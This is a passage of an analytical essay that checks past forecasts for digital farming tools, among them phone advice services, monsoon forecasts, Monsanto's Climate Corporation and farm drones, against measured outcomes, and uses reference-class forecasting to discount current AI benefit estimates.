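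The economists also estimated yields from satellite images of each farmer's main plot, which do not depend on farmers' memories. These estimates showed a gain in the first year and none in the second. Cole and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to mapping the plot boundaries only once, although farmers changed how much of the land they planted. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for a second-year gain comes from what farmers told interviewers. Two of the economists work for Precision Development (PxD), the nonprofit that built the service, and a third sits on its board.

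Even the smaller gain can be worth more than the service costs. The average yield in Odisha is 2,354 kilograms a hectare, so a 1.74 percent gain is 41 kilograms. At an assumed 25 cents a kilogram, that is about $10 a hectare before any extra spending on seed, fertilizer or labor. Cole and Fernando quote an estimate of $2 per farmer per year for running a similar service in the state. If someone had forecast a 15 percent gain, the measured-to-forecast ratio would be about 0.12, but a farmer with one hectare would still have gained several times the cost of the service. The trial was too small to measure profit precisely, which Cole and colleagues estimate would have required about ten times as many farmers.

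Farmers might not pay for digital advice. The growers in Gujarat would have paid about $2 for nine months of a service that then cost $7 to provide. Farmers can get the same advice free from neighbors who have it, and they can't judge its quality before buying it. Even afterward, they can't always tell whether it helped, because one good harvest may be due to rain. Farmers' reluctance to pay is a problem for forecasts of a large commercial market and a reason for governments to fund the advice.

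### Monsoon forecasts made with AI

Rice and cotton growers who sow too early lose seed if the rains stall, and those who wait too long lose part of the season. In May and June 2025, the Indian government texted about 38 million farmers in 13 states AI-generated forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, two to four weeks ahead. The rains came early that year and then stalled for about 20 days. The system correctly predicted the stall, according to *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* and other accounts from the University of Chicago, whose researchers worked on the project.

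*India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, a news article, says that 38 million farmers "benefited", but that is the number of farmers the government sent a message to. The benefit depends on how many of them read the message, believed it, changed their plans and were better off as a result.

PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes the one randomized part of the program. In Odisha, farmers in 57 administrative blocks got a text message and a recorded call, and farmers in 61 blocks got only the text message. Interviewers then phoned 2,058 of them. Both groups received the forecast, so the comparison can measure the effect of adding a call but not the effect of the forecast itself. PxD lists the experiment as completed but gives no results.

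The program also surveyed more than 26,000 farmers in three states about whether they remembered and used the forecasts. The surveys had no comparison group. In Odisha, 70 percent of the sample came from farmers who had listened most to earlier forecasts, so an unweighted average of the answers would overstate how many farmers listen.

The best evidence that such forecasts change decisions comes from a trial of a different forecast in the state of Telangana. Researchers randomized access to a prediction from the Potsdam Institute for Climate, issued roughly 40 days before the rains. J-PAL reports that the forecast was right in each of the previous ten years and would have been right in about 73 percent of the past fifty. *Weather Forecasts* (2025), a review from the Innovation Commission, reports that farmers who had expected a shorter season than was forecast planted more land, added crops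 and spent 34 percent more before harvest, while those who had expected a longer season cut back.

An article on the University of Chicago's climate website states that early forecasts "nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes". That would be many times larger than any effect in the trials of advice. A forecast can change income more than yield, because a farmer warned of a poor season can save on seed and find other work. But without the income figures and their margin of error, the claim is not a sound basis for valuing the 2025 messages. The Indian government nevertheless planned to build the method into a national forecasting system for 2026, according to Agri Times.

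### Chatbots

AI chatbots can answer a farmer's specific questions by voice in a local language, and some can diagnose a pest from a photograph. No randomized trial has yet reported how these chatbots affect yields or incomes.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 8.2 million queries to Kisan e-Mitra, an Indian government chatbot | Questions about farm subsidy payments, not about growing crops |
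| Nearly 600,000 users of FarmerChat, from the nonprofit Digital Green | Reach |
| A survey of 450 Kenyan users of FarmerChat | What users remember doing, without a comparison group |
| A survey of over 800 farmers who tried prototype services in Kenya and India | Satisfaction and first impressions |
| Incomes "up to 24%" and yields "up to 17%" higher | Digital Green's claims about its work as a whole, which includes videos |

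The first row comes from the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, the next two from the survey firm 60 Decibels, the fourth from *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) and the last from Digital Green. An "up to" figure is the best case, and an average can't be calculated from it.

Stewart Collis of the Gates Foundation, which funds this work, told Qian (2026), in the Chinese business-news article *让非洲小农户用上中国大模型，现实吗？*, that AI could raise small farmers' productivity by 15 percent and their incomes by up to 25 percent, or $160 to $170 a season in Africa. He gave no year. If chatbots match the pooled trials of earlier services, the measured-to-forecast ratio for productivity will be about 0.27.

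Services that let farmers ask follow-up questions may do better than the clumsier ones that came before. Trials so far give mixed evidence that tailored advice is worth more. A rice app in Nigeria worked well, but in East Africa, text messages with local soil details did not increase lime purchases more than plain messages did. In one of the East African experiments, farmers could request a free call, and only 13 percent did. Collis acknowledged that about 60 percent of farmers in some areas where the foundation works still have basic phones.

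Better advice also can't remove every obstacle. In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) imagines a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that eats maize, but recommends a spray she can't afford.

Several trials are under way. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate et al., 2025) describes a trial of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages. Researchers help farmers in half the villages install the app, and some villages also see a motivational video. The trial runs until March 2027. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (AEA RCT Registry) describes a trial in 317 villages, due to end in December 2027. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (AEA RCT Registry) covers 240 maize villages in Nigeria, but every farmer in that trial can use the AI tool,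 so it can only compare ways of presenting the advice.

The Kenyan trial plans to include 3,000 farmers. Its main outcomes are farmers' use of the advice, their knowledge and their farming practices, with yields and income secondary. If yields vary as much as in the earlier example, the smallest gain it could reliably detect is about 5 percent at best, and larger if farmers in the same village have similar harvests. The trial should therefore be large enough to test Collis's figure of 15 percent, but it could easily miss a gain of 2 or 3 percent, which would be worth far more than a cheap chatbot costs to run.

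## Two commercial forecasts that have come due: farm data and drones

Most large forecasts for digital farming run to 2030 or 2050, or have no date, but two well-known commercial ones from 2013 are old enough to check, at least in part. The seed company Monsanto made one when it bought a farm-data firm. The US drone industry's trade association made the other, which covered 2015 to 2025.

### What Monsanto promised

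On October 2, 2013, Monsanto announced that it would pay about $930 million in cash for the Climate Corporation. Software engineers and data scientists, some of them from Google, had founded the firm in 2006. It simulated the weather over individual fields and sold crop insurance, weather insurance and online planning tools.

In presenting the deal, Monsanto called data science "a potential opportunity of $20 billion beyond Monsanto's core focus today". The two companies also estimated that most farmers had untapped yield of "up to 30 bushels to 50 bushels" an acre on their corn land, and believed that advances in data science could help further unlock it.

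Taken literally, neither statement could be proved wrong by later events. "Up to" makes the yield figure a maximum, and "can help" leaves open how much of the gain would come from data rather than better seed or anything else. Neither number has a target date. Monsanto also warned investors, in the usual legal notice, that results might differ materially.

Agri-Pulse (2013), a farm policy news service, repeated the yield estimate with its qualifications. AgWeb's headline, *Monsanto Eyes Bump of 50 Bushels Per Acre*, included only the top of the range, but the article explained where the bushels would come from. Kerry Preete, a Monsanto vice president, told reporters that farmers make about 40 decisions on every field each year, and the company expected small improvements in each decision to add up.

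A gain of 30 to 50 bushels requires only 0.75 to 1.25 bushels per decision. But the decisions overlap, as Goldman Sachs's five tools did, and many of them fall on the flat part of the profit curve, where small changes have little effect on profit. The national corn yield usually takes 16 to 27 years to rise by 30 to 50 bushels.

### Acres signed up and acres paid for

The Climate Corporation's software, later sold as Climate FieldView, spread quickly. The table's figures come from PrecisionAg's *Climate Corp*, Fortune's *Monsanto's Climate Corp to Expand Digital Farming Platform* (2016), AgriBusiness Global's *Monsanto Announces New Climate FieldView Features, Enhancements*, Bayer's *FieldView Rolls Out New Capabilities For Post Harvest Analysis and Reporting* and Bayer (2024). The first two figures for paying acres cover a single premium product.

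| Date | Acres on the platform | Paying acres |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 50 million | 1 million |
| 2015 | 75 million | 5 million |
| August 2016 | 92 million | 13 million |
| 2017 | 120 million | 35 million |
| August 2023 | 220 million "subscribed" | not separated |
| November 2024 | 250 million "subscribed" | not separated |

The number of acres on the platform is a poor measure of benefit. In 2015 the company announced that farmers had mapped nearly 45 percent of US corn and soybean acres in its software, but they used the premium product on only one in 15 of those acres. A year later, most of the acres had only free services such as rainfall totals. A field counted the same whether the farmer checked its rainfall once or used the software to plan every pass.

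Monsanto had spent more than $1 billion on its digital platform, according to a Reuters report that Fortune carried in August 2016. The platform did not yet bring in much revenue, and many farmers, whose own profits were shrinking, had not fully embraced such products. Hugh Grant, Monsanto's chief executive, then told investors to expect 300 to 400 million paying acres by 2025. He also expected gross profit "in the range of a few hundred million dollars", which is 1 or 2 percent of $20 billion. The two amounts measure different things, since the $20 billion presumably described sales open to the whole industry, but an investor who had heard only the larger number would have had little idea what Monsanto itself expected to earn.

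The accuracy of Grant's acreage forecast depends on whether all "subscribed" acres are paid. If all 250 million were, the ratio of measured to forecast acres was between 0.63 and 0.83 a year before the deadline, and another year of growth at the recent pace would have brought it to between 0.7 and 0.9. But Bayer's *Digital Farming's Leading Platform* describes many features as open to every user, with paid upgrades. If the total includes free users' acres, as early totals did, and the paid share is the same as in 2017, only about 73 million acres are paid and the ratio is about 0.2.

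Monsanto's year-ahead targets were more reliable. According to Investigate Midwest, farmers paid for the service on 14 million acres in 2016, and the Climate Corporation aimed for 25 million in 2017. It reached 35 million. FoodIngredientsFirst reported a target of 50 million for fiscal 2018, the year Bayer completed its purchase of Monsanto.

The revenue is hard to measure, but list prices give a rough range. The Climate Corporation's *Climate FieldView Plus* (2018) lists a subscription at $999 a year, and advanced seed prescriptions and nitrogen management together at another $4 an acre. If all 250 million subscribed acres were on 2,000-acre farms that bought everything at those prices, Bayer would take in about $1.1 billion a year, or 6 percent of $20 billion. If those farms bought only the subscription, it would take in $125 million. Actual revenue is probably closer to the lower figure,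 and some users may pay nothing.

### What farmers gained from the data

Those prices also suggest that the yield gain was smaller than promised. The full package cost a 2,000-acre farm $4.50 an acre, or about one bushel of corn at $4. If the software reliably added 30 bushels, worth $120, a seller that kept the 30 percent assumed by Goldman Sachs's analysts could have charged $36. At the same share, a price of $4.50 implies a gain of $15, or less than 4 bushels. This is a rough guide because new platforms often charge little to attract customers, but the discount would have to be almost 90 percent to fit the original estimate.

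Bayer's own evidence is thin for a platform of this size. Bayer cites a survey of 2,000 farmers worldwide in which users of digital tools overwhelmingly reported better yields and lower costs, but the survey covers only what users believe about digital tools in general. Bayer's *Bringing Science, Data and Precision Together to Unlock Corn's Full Potential* has firmer figures for its variable-rate nitrogen recommendations. More than 1,900 growers who used them gained an average of 5 bags a hectare, and 80 percent saw some gain. If these are the 60-kilogram bags that Brazilian growers use, the average is about 5 bushels an acre, a sixth of the low end of the 2013 range.

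In the second program, Bayer's software matches its corn hybrids to fields, and the recommended hybrid beat a competitor's 70 percent of the time. That win rate reflects Bayer's seed as well as its data. The program covers about 450,000 acres, or roughly one in every 550 subscribed acres.

Farm data has nonetheless spread and influenced decisions. In surveys by Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer, dealers estimated that farmers used a data analysis service on 13 percent of acres in 2017, 38 percent in 2022 and 31 percent in 2025. In 2025, 38 percent of dealers said that records pooled from many farms had a major influence on nitrogen decisions, up from around 10 percent in 2017. Lowenberg-DeBoer's 1997 argument that the records would be most useful when pooled seems to have held up better than the forecast of 30 to 50 bushels.

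In 2016 Grant called FieldView "the Amazon of agriculture", a store where outside developers would sell their own applications. Bayer now uses it largely to support its other products. By 2025, according to Bayer's *Digital Farming's Leading Software Platform*, Canadian farmers in the company's rebate program could get back half of their subscription fee. Microsoft says Bayer moved FieldView's data systems onto a Microsoft service to cut costs and free up Bayer's staff.

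In February 2026, Bayer (2026) announced that US farmers could send FieldView prescriptions wirelessly to John Deere's software, and presented this as a way to get the full value of Preceon, its corn-growing system. Until then, more than twelve years after the Climate Corporation deal, many customers had carried the files to the tractor on thumb drives. The purchase may still have paid for itself by helping to sell seed, which paid acres do not measure. Farmers would share in that gain only if the seed also earned them more.

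### How the drone industry reached $82 billion

In March 2013, the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), which represents drone makers, forecast in *The Economic Impact of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration in the United States* that civilian drones would have an economic impact of $82.1 billion between 2015 and 2025 and create 103,776 jobs. Farming accounted for $75.6 billion of the total, according to Dillow's *What is the drone industry really worth?* (2013). Police, firefighters and other public safety agencies accounted for $3.2 billion, and all other uses for another $3.2 billion.

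AUVSI hired Darryl Jenkins, an airline analyst, and Bijan Vasigh, an economist, to make the forecast. Their telephone interviews with 30 industry experts suggested sales of about 150,000 farm drones a year once the market matured, and scaling up Japanese sales by the amount of farmland gave 165,000. Jenkins and Vasigh used 100,000 and called it conservative. They assumed sales would double in the second year, grow by half in the third, and then grow 5 percent a year. They roughly doubled the manufacturers' spending to include suppliers and the shops where workers would spend their wages.

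With this growth schedule, the first year determines everything. The forecast impact for 2015 was $2.28 billion, and the total is

$2.28 billion × (1 + 2 + 3 + 3.15 + … + 4.43) = $2.28 billion × 36.1 = about $82 billion.

If first-year sales were a tenth of the forecast and then grew as Jenkins and Vasigh expected, the total would be $8 billion.

The forecast is easier to judge by the number of drones it implied. Aviation Week's *AUVSI* reported that the forecast assumed annual sales of 110,000 by 2018, mostly of machines costing $30,000 to $40,000. On that schedule, Americans would buy about 1.26 million drones by 2025, more than 1.1 million of them for farming. Jenkins and Vasigh expected a drone to last 11 years, so nearly all would still be flying, which is more than one farm drone for every two of the country's roughly 1.9 million farms.

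The Japanese comparison doesn't seem to support such numbers. AUVSI's chief executive told Aviation Week that almost 2,400 unmanned aircraft did 90 percent of Japan's crop spraying. The United States has somewhat under 40 times as much arable land as Japan, so the same density would give it about 90,000 aircraft in total. Jenkins and Vasigh expected American farmers to buy about 100,000 in 2018 alone and more each year after that, a forecast Jenkins called "very, very conservative".

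The $75.6 billion counts the money spent on making drones, whether or not anyone uses them, and does not estimate what farmers would gain. Jenkins and Vasigh expected farmers to save on pesticide but left those savings out. AUVSI divided the impact among the states by their aerospace employment, which gave Connecticut $3.2 billion and Iowa less than $1 billion.

### Early criticism

Solomon and Colin Snow, a drone market analyst, published a critique of the forecast before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, issued its rules for commercial drones. They questioned its authors, AUVSI's leaders, and about 20 people who worked in precision agriculture. They concluded that AUVSI had commissioned the numbers to help states lobby for drone test sites and to press the FAA to move faster. The estimate that each year of delay would cost the country $10 billion fits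 that purpose.

Solomon and Snow also objected to the methods. AUVSI had picked many of the experts, and Solomon compared asking them how big a future market would be to asking 30 people how many clouds are in the sky. Japan was a poor model because one unmanned helicopter, the Yamaha RMAX, dominated its market. It sprayed small, often steep rice fields, while American corn farms can cover thousands of acres. Solomon and Snow's interviews showed growing interest in drones but no rush to buy.

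They were right about the pace, but their own prediction has not held up well. Solomon thought imaging was "almost certain to be the dominant use" of drones on American corn, soybeans and wheat, yet by 2025 spraying had caught up with imaging.

### What American farms did with drones

The FAA's rules took effect in August 2016, later than the forecast assumed. AUVSI had listed the rules among the forecast's conditions, along with economic growth of at least 3 percent a year and adoption as fast as Japan's. Jenkins and Vasigh wrote that without the rules, their figures would only measure a lost opportunity. The delay explains only part of the shortfall. If the whole schedule were moved back two years, to a 2017 start, the forecast would still include nine years of sales and an impact of $62 billion by 2025.

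Drone use fell far short even of that. In the 2025 Purdue survey, dealers estimated that farmers used drone images on 8 percent of acres and that drones applied inputs such as pesticide on 8 percent. If drones had sprayed 8 percent of the roughly 300 million acres of US harvested cropland, and each had covered only 2,000 acres a year, about 12,000 drones could have done the work, or 1 percent of the farm fleet in the forecast. Camera drones would add to the count, but most cost far less than $30,000. Spending on farm drones was almost certainly less than a tenth of the forecast.

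The forecast was much closer for drones in general. Owners had registered nearly half a million commercial drones with the FAA by the end of 2020, and AUVSI's schedule implies sales of about 550,000 by then. Most were cheap camera drones used for photography, surveying and inspection, which Jenkins and Vasigh had expected to make up only a few percent of the market. The FAA's prediction, quoted by Dillow in 2013, was far too low at 30,000 drones by the end of the decade.

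### Spraying drones

Spray drones have been the most successful farm drones. China has the largest fleet, with roughly a quarter of a million by the mid-2020s. Many of them spray small rice and wheat fields that people used to treat with backpack sprayers, so farmers save labor and breathe in less pesticide. Even this fleet is less than a quarter of what AUVSI's schedule implied for American farms alone.

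Dealers in the United States estimated that drones treated 5 percent of acres in 2023 and 8 percent in 2025, though the survey is too small to be sure how fast the share grew. Among dealers with their own drone crews, around two thirds of the work was spraying fungicide on corn. Corn needs fungicide in midsummer, when it is too tall for many ground sprayers and the soil may be too wet for any. Japan's steep, flooded rice fields posed a similar problem, so the Japanese example helped predict what drones would do on farms, although it was misleading about how many farmers would buy them.

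Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer report that dealers spent an average of $62,000 to equip, license and train each drone crew, usually two workers with one or two drones, and another $13,000 a month to run it. At a hypothetical fee of $15 an acre, a crew would need to spray about 870 acres a month to cover its running costs, and another 4,100 acres in total to repay the initial investment. But the season for corn fungicide lasts only a few weeks, and farmers can also hire a crop duster, which covers ground much faster.

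Imaging drones were cheap and easy to fly, but many dealers lost money on the images. Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer suggest this may be because much imagery isn't tied to the sale of an input. Imagery, like yield maps, also provides only information, whereas spraying drones and guidance do part of the field work.

Rules also delayed the heavier drones used for spraying. The 2016 rules covered drones weighing less than 55 pounds, which was enough to carry a camera. A drone with a useful tank usually weighs more than that when full, so it needs an exemption, and its operator needs a separate certificate to apply pesticide. Jenkins and Vasigh had treated imaging and spraying as one market that would open on one date.

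### Forecasts by people with something to sell

Monsanto and AUVSI could both produce large numbers without inventing anything. Monsanto chose to publish an upper limit on the day it had to explain a $930 million purchase to its shareholders. AUVSI chose to measure total economic impact, which doubles direct spending and counts every drone as a gain whether or not it is useful. Readers can allow for this by asking what decision a forecast was meant to influence and whether the forecaster would lose anything if it were wrong.

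A forecaster with a stake in the outcome can also aim too low. Monsanto set a target of 25 million paid acres for 2017 and exceeded it by 40 percent. Investors check next year's target and punish a company for missing it, so executives have good reason to choose one they expect to beat. The $20 billion forecast had no date, so nobody could hold Monsanto to it.

These two cases can't show how often commercial forecasts about farm technology fail. People still discuss them because the numbers were huge and the results disappointing, and a sample chosen that way would contain mostly failures even if most forecasts were sound. High forecasts are also more likely to become well known, since newspapers gave AUVSI's $82 billion more attention than they would have given a cautious estimate of the same market.

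Two cases would be too few to establish a failure rate even if they had been chosen at random. If one in four forecasts failed badly, both forecasts in a random pair would fail badly one time in 16. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, two failures out of two are consistent with a true failure rate from about 22 to 100 percent. To estimate the real rate, a researcher would need to list every dated forecast that companies and trade groups published in, say, 2013, without looking at the outcomes, and then score them all, including routine ones such as a target for the next year's paid acres.

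## How much to discount current claims about the benefits of AI

Most forecasts of what AI will do for its users are too recent to check against results, but readers can check about thirty years of similar forecasts about farming. How well that record applies to AI depends on whether a forecast is about what the software can do, what its sellers will earn, or what its users will gain.

### Claims in circulation

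One of the largest estimates for farming comes from McKinsey's *From bytes to bushels* (2024), which also ran that November in The Philippine Star as *How Gen AI can shape the future of agriculture* (2024). It estimates that AI can create $100 billion of value in crop and livestock production ("on the acre") and another $150 billion inside the companies that supply farmers or buy from them. In a summary, *Feeding the future*, McKinsey writes "could create" instead of "can create", and neither version gives a target year.

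The title credits generative AI, the kind that writes text and answers questions, but McKinsey expects most of the $150 billion to come from analytical AI, which makes predictions from orderly data such as sales records. Some of that money would come from farmers. One of the firm's examples is software that recommends prices to farm suppliers based on what customers have been willing to pay before. If a dealer uses it to charge a farmer $2 more an acre, the dealer gains what the farmer loses, and agriculture as a whole gains nothing.

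*How AI is reshaping the global food system*, a 2026 article from another consulting firm, BCG, reports that the chatbot FarmerChat has answered over 5 million questions from more than 830,000 farmers, or about six per farmer. Each answer costs 35 cents, compared with $35 for a conversation with an extension worker. The real saving is far smaller than the $173 million you get by multiplying that difference by 5 million questions, because nobody would have paid for 5 million conversations at $35. The figures don't show whether anyone's harvest grew. BCG also reports that John Deere's camera-guided sprayers halved chemical use on average and covered 5 million acres in 2025, up from 1 million in 2024.

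Estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy differ several-fold. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs, which also made the 70 percent forecast for crops, estimated that generative AI could eventually raise the world's yearly output by 7 percent. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that over ten years AI would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66 percent and output by about 1 percent.

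Acemoglu's calculation has the same form as the one for farm tools, with tasks in place of acres. Tasks that AI could affect make up about 20 percent of the economy. Acemoglu assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to use AI on 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which is 4.6 percent of the economy, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a gain of 0.66 percent. If companies instead used AI on all the exposed tasks and saved 30 percent, the gain would be 6 percent, close to the Goldman figure. Acemoglu took the savings from trials of 2023 models, and AI has improved greatly since, so both the 23 percent and the 14.4 percent now look low.

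### How reference-class forecasting works

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people make poor predictions because they focus on the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's favorite example, which comes from a team he belonged to that was writing a high-school curriculum in Israel. The team members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. When someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken, the expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. The team continued anyway and finished eight years later, and schools made little use of the curriculum.

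Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new one, measures how far each project's outcome was from its forecast, and uses the spread of those differences to adjust the new forecast.

Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi studied the budgets of 172 finished roads for the British government. About half of the roads had gone over budget by no more than 15 percent, and 80 percent by no more than 32 percent. For a road estimated at £100 million, a planner who accepts an even chance of overspending should therefore budget £115 million, and one who wants to be 80 percent sure of staying within budget should budget £132 million.

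The method depends heavily on the choice of reference class. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013) compared forecast and actual traffic in the opening year of 27 rail and 183 road projects. Excluding two unusual German lines, rail projects carried on average 51 percent fewer passengers than forecast, while road traffic was 9.5 percent higher than forecast. Across the remaining 208 projects, traffic averaged about 2 percent above forecast. A planner who treated all transport projects as one class would therefore see no need for a correction, and would build railways for about twice as many passengers as used them.

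Pooling farm technologies can mislead in the same way, because automated guidance and variable-rate application had such different histories. A single discount for all digital agriculture would be too large for guidance and too small for variable-rate application.

Flyvbjerg also distinguishes honest optimism from deliberate exaggeration by people competing for money. Honest forecasters can use reference classes to correct their own estimates. Promoters who exaggerate on purpose have no reason to, but the investors and officials who read their forecasts can make the correction themselves.

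### The farm forecasts as a reference class

Few of the farm forecasts include both a quantity and a date and also have a measured outcome. The table lists seven that allow at least a rough ratio between forecast and outcome.

| Forecast | What it predicted | Measured-to-forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Monsanto's target for 2017 | Paid acres | 1.4 |
| Dealers in 2017, for 2020 | Share of acres farmers manage with 14 tools | 0.8 |
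| Dealers in 2022, for 2025 | Share of dealers offering 21 services | 0.6 |
| Monsanto's forecast for 2025 | Paid acres | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Drone trade association, 2015–2025 | Spending on farm drones | below 0.1 |
| Monsanto in 2013 | Extra corn per acre from farm data | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Goldman Sachs in 2016 | Gain per acre from precise fertilizing | below 0.1 |

Forecasts of how widely farmers or dealers would adopt a tool were more accurate than the two forecasts of gain per acre. Forecasts for one to three years ahead were also more accurate than those for a decade ahead. A strict scoring would be less harsh on the forecasts in the last two rows, because Monsanto's range was a maximum and Goldman's figure assumed newer equipment.

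Seven cases are too few to give percentiles the way 172 roads can. They are also not a random sample. The table leaves out the greatest success, automated guidance, because nobody in the 1990s published a figure for it that could be checked. The ratios are good evidence that forecasts of gain deserve more suspicion than forecasts of reach, but weak evidence about the exact size of any correction.

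### McKinsey's estimate, reworked

McKinsey expects up to half of the $100 billion to come from better management of yields, through tools such as a virtual agronomist that combines data on weather, soil and pests. Multiplying that $50 billion by a ratio of 0.1 or 0.2 would be unfair, because it is only 1.25 percent of the output of the world's food production industry, which McKinsey puts at $4 trillion. That could mean a gain of 1.25 percent on every farm or 5 percent on a quarter of them, both far below the 18 percent that Goldman expected from fertilizer alone.

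Rebuilding the estimate from tools with a known record is safer. The benefit is the share of farm output the tool reaches, times the gain on that output, times $4 trillion. Each row of the table takes both the share and the gain from the same past tool, because the tools that spread widely were often not the ones that helped a lot.

| If AI advice did as well as | Reach | Gain on the output reached | Yearly benefit |
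|---|---|---|---|
| Variable-rate application | 37% | 0.6% | $9 billion |
| Phone advice to small farmers | 13% | 4% | $21 billion |
| Yield and soil mapping | 44% | 1.6% | $28 billion |
| Automated guidance | 58% | 1.4% | $32 billion |

For the three machine tools, reach is the share of US corn acres on which each was used in 2016. The gain is USDA's estimate of extra operating profit on corn farms in 2010, divided by the value of an acre's corn, roughly $610. For phone advice, reach is the share of potential African users who had registered by 2019, and the gain is the average yield increase across the pooled trials.

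The discounted estimate is $9 billion to $32 billion, or between a fifth and two thirds of the $50 billion. Most of the discount accounts for farmers who won't use the software, because McKinsey's implied gain of 1.25 percent is already about what past tools delivered on farms that used them.

Several of these inputs could be far off. American corn growers adopt machinery faster than most of the world's farmers, so the reach figures for the three machine tools are on the high side. Reach also varies widely within one country. Precision Farming Dealer's *Purdue measures precision payoffs on 570 farms in 21 years* reports that by 2022 nearly 80 percent of the Kansas farms studied used automated guidance, but only a little over 20 percent used variable-rate fertilizer and 15 percent variable-rate seeding.

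The gains for the machine tools exclude the cost of owning the equipment. Counting it would cut the benefit in those three rows to between $2 billion and $5 billion. These smaller figures are the better guide to the driverless machines that McKinsey expects to provide part of the other $50 billion. The larger figures suit a chatbot better because it adds hardly any overhead when it runs on a phone the farmer already owns.

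The estimate could also be too low. If phone advice reached farms producing half of the world's output and still raised yields by 4 percent, it would be worth $80 billion, more than McKinsey claims. That would require the advice to help well-informed farmers as much as it helped farmers who had never met an agronomist. The Kansas accounts suggest otherwise, and Fiechter concluded from them that well-managed farms have no strong financial reason to hurry.

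### Reasons to expect the same pattern

Better software does not change how much a farmer's profit depends on the fertilizer rate. In the earlier example of an uneven cornfield, a perfect nitrogen map was worth only $3.20 an acre, so even an AI model ten times better at predicting crop response cannot earn the farmer more than that. AI could be worth more in decisions where mistakes are expensive, such as when to sow before an uncertain monsoon, or in jobs it does itself, such as finding weeds.

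Fiechter expects the industry to overestimate AI-driven scouting, robotics and autonomous machines, as it did earlier tools, unless it changes how it forecasts. Fiechter explained to AgTechNavigator that discussions of adoption often leave out how difficult it is to fit a new technology into a modern farm and how long it takes to learn its true value. Fiechter thinks forecasts will be more accurate for tools that fit in easily and pay consistently on many farms.

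McKinsey also writes that too many of the companies it advises spend most of their AI budget on building the technology and neglect getting people to use it, which the firm calls a critical challenge for agriculture. Realizing the $100 billion would depend on overcoming that challenge too.

Adoption is also often partial. A 2021 survey of 880 farmers in Argentina's main crop region, described in Purdue Agribusiness Review, covered digital tools, precision agriculture, online buying and the use of farm waste for energy. Three quarters of the farmers had adopted something. The largest group, 45 percent of the sample, used at least one technology but had not taken up the full set in any of the four areas, and only 5 percent were high adopters in all of them. A forecaster who counted everyone with one tool as a user would be right about how many farmers used the technology but would greatly overstate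 the benefit.

The forecasters also have something to sell, as they did before. BCG ends its article by telling agriculture companies that the advantage will go to those who move first, much as A.T. Kearney's consultants did in 2016, and both firms earn fees from companies that decide to move. This is a reason to look for independent measurements, though it is not evidence that the forecasts are false.

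Dealers have overestimated most of the services they planned to sell, but they are lukewarm about AI. In the 2026 Purdue survey, 40 percent expected it to lead to better crop recommendations and 18 percent expected it to lower their own costs, according to CropLife. The survey had only 96 respondents. Dealers may also have a motive to play AI down, since BCG expects it to give any farmer with a smartphone the kind of advice that dealers now sell. Still, most respondents did not expect better recommendations, even though their industry tends toward optimism, so a forecast of large gains from those recommendations needs good evidence.

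### Reasons to expect something different

General-purpose AI has spread among farmers faster than any precision tool did. All Ag News' *Farm AI Adoption Grows While Trust Questions Remain* reports that 75 percent of farmers and ranchers in a 2026 MorganMyers survey said they had used tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini in their operations. Nearly half of those users, or just over a third of all respondents, relied on them at least weekly. ChatGPT had been public for less than four years by then, while guidance systems took about twenty years to reach half of US corn acres.

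The survey probably reached farmers who were keener on technology than those USDA surveys, since USDA found that only 22 percent of farms used any precision practice in 2025. Use was lowest among older farmers, small operations and growers of row crops such as corn, for whom most farm software is made. Even so, a forecast that farmers would take two decades to try AI would already be wrong.

The benefit of AI depends on what farmers use it for. MorganMyers found that most use was practical and business-focused, and that farmers used general tools more than ones built for agriculture. AI can draft a letter to a landlord or summarize a contract on the spot, much as guidance directly steers a tractor. Nitrogen advice has no benefit until the farmer has decided how to use it and a growing season has passed. Claims about AI for office work are therefore better compared with the history of guidance,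 and claims about AI for agronomic advice with the history of yield maps.

AI also changes much faster than farm machinery. A variable-rate spreader bought in 2015 did much the same job as one from 2005, but an AI model from the start of 2025 is a poor guide to one from the end of 2026. Flyvbjerg concedes that it is hard to find a good reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, for unfamiliar technologies, and that past cases cannot predict an outcome more extreme than any of them.

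Discounting every AI forecast because drones disappointed farmers in 2015 could repeat a mistake Danish road planners made. Traffic fell during the oil crises of the 1970s, and the planners adjusted their models as if the fall would last. When traffic boomed in the 1980s, the average error in their forecasts rose from 3 to 55 percent, all on the low side. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this assumption drag, which means keeping an assumption after the data have contradicted it.

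### Capability, revenue and benefit

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low, whereas the farm forecasts tended to be too high. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

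| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
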